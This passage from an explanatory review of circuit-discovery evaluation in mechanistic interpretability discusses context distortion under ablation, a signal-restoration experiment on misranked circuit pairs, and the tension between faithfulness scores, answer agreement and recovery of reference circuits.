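On Docstring, the hand-found circuit reproduces only about a third of the model's answers, and three of the four methods do better on average with the same number of edges (24). A method could therefore raise its recovery score on Docstring by moving towards a circuit that works less well. On IOI, the hand-found circuit does better than every method's average, so matching it closely is a sensible aim.

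### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally during a test, but many of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. These replacements may disrupt one circuit more than another, and the less disrupted circuit gets the higher score even if it is worse at reproducing the model.

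To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results, 50 from each group of tasks. Half had been misranked with resampling, a quarter with averages and a quarter with zeros. In each pair, Q had to differ by at least 0.5 points, and F had to favour the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. The average difference in Q was 3.36 points.

For each pair, they gave both circuits some of the signals the intact model would have supplied on the same prompt. They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them and restored a random selection of groups, starting with 80 percent and going down to 5 percent. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, ten at each of five levels. An attempt succeeded if, on both the validation and held-out prompts, F then favoured the circuit with the higher original Q.

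At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampling. Restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough for 60 pairs, typically by changing the inputs of a single component.

This shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside both of them. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse the ranking by luck. If each random selection had a 20 percent chance of reversing a ranking, ten attempts would produce at least one reversal 89 percent of the time. Checking on new prompts guards against a selection that works only on the prompts used to find it, but a selection that reverses the ranking by luck may do so on both sets.

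The experiment lacks a control set of correctly ranked pairs. If restoring random signals reversed those just as often, the experiment would show that close rankings are fragile, not that the intact signals correct them. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. They also point out that restored signals may carry information the circuit could not compute on its own, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

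### What agreement with the model measures

The study treats Q as the better guide to which circuit is right, but Q has the same weakness as F, because both come from runs in which everything outside the circuit carries replacement activations. This matters most for the high error rates with zeros. In that case, F measures how well a circuit works when the activations outside it are set to zero, while Q measures how well it works when they are taken from other prompts. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the difference between the two kinds of ablation. Using zeros for both scores might change which circuits count as better or worse.

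When both scores use resampling, they share the same ablation, so distortion affects both and can't be the whole reason they disagree. They then differ only in their prompts and in what they measure in the output. Geng and colleagues did not recompute Q after restoring signals, so it is unclear whether the circuit they call better would still have been better in the repaired context.

KL divergence and answer agreement can conflict even when neither is wrong. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first and 1.57 for the second, but only the second gives the same answer as the model. Someone who wants to explain why the model was almost undecided should prefer the first circuit, although it fails on answer agreement.

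Something similar may have happened on IOI. EAP-IG's circuits matched slightly fewer of the model's answers than the hand-found circuit did, but in 23 of 30 comparisons an EAP-IG circuit scored better on F than the reference despite having a lower Q. Those circuits may match the model's probabilities better while getting a few close decisions wrong.

Q also measures behaviour, not structure, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In their results on the InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the reference circuit in nine of the ten models and tied with it at 100 percent in the other. The reference in these models is the circuit that training was meant to install, so judged by behaviour alone, EAP-IG's circuits appear better than the correct ones. The differences are at most 2.5 points, and the references include every outgoing edge of their nodes, some of which are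 probably useless. EAP-IG could have replaced those with edges that help a little.

### Errors that only one standard can detect

A recovery score can detect unnecessary parts that a faithfulness test often misses, because adding edges that play no role in a task usually leaves the output unchanged. Adding edges that carry some other useful signal can even improve it. Recovery can also reveal a missing backup head. Hanna and colleagues therefore suggest that overlap with a reference circuit could serve as a measure of completeness. Many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be nearly unique. This works only if the reference circuit is complete, and they doubt that hand-found circuits are.

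Wang and colleagues tested completeness without a reference circuit by ablating random sets of components in both the circuit and the model and checking that the two stayed similar. Hanna and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear how to choose the sets.

Measuring faithfulness can reveal a broken path or a single missing edge that the rest of the circuit depends on. It can also reveal a flawed reference circuit, as it did for Docstring.

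When a circuit matches the reference well but is unfaithful, testing the reference under the same ablation helps locate the problem. If the reference is also unfaithful, the reference or the ablation is probably at fault. If the reference is faithful, the search has missed something essential. When a circuit is faithful but matches the reference poorly, researchers can ablate the reference components it contains. If the behaviour survives, the circuit produces it another way. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit relies on part of the known mechanism, and the low overlap may come from superfluous edges in either circuit.

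Hanna and colleagues propose narrowing the gap between recovery and faithfulness by weighting each edge by its importance. Missing the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer would then lower a method's recovery score far more than missing a trivial edge. This would require researchers to publish an importance score for every edge in a reference circuit.
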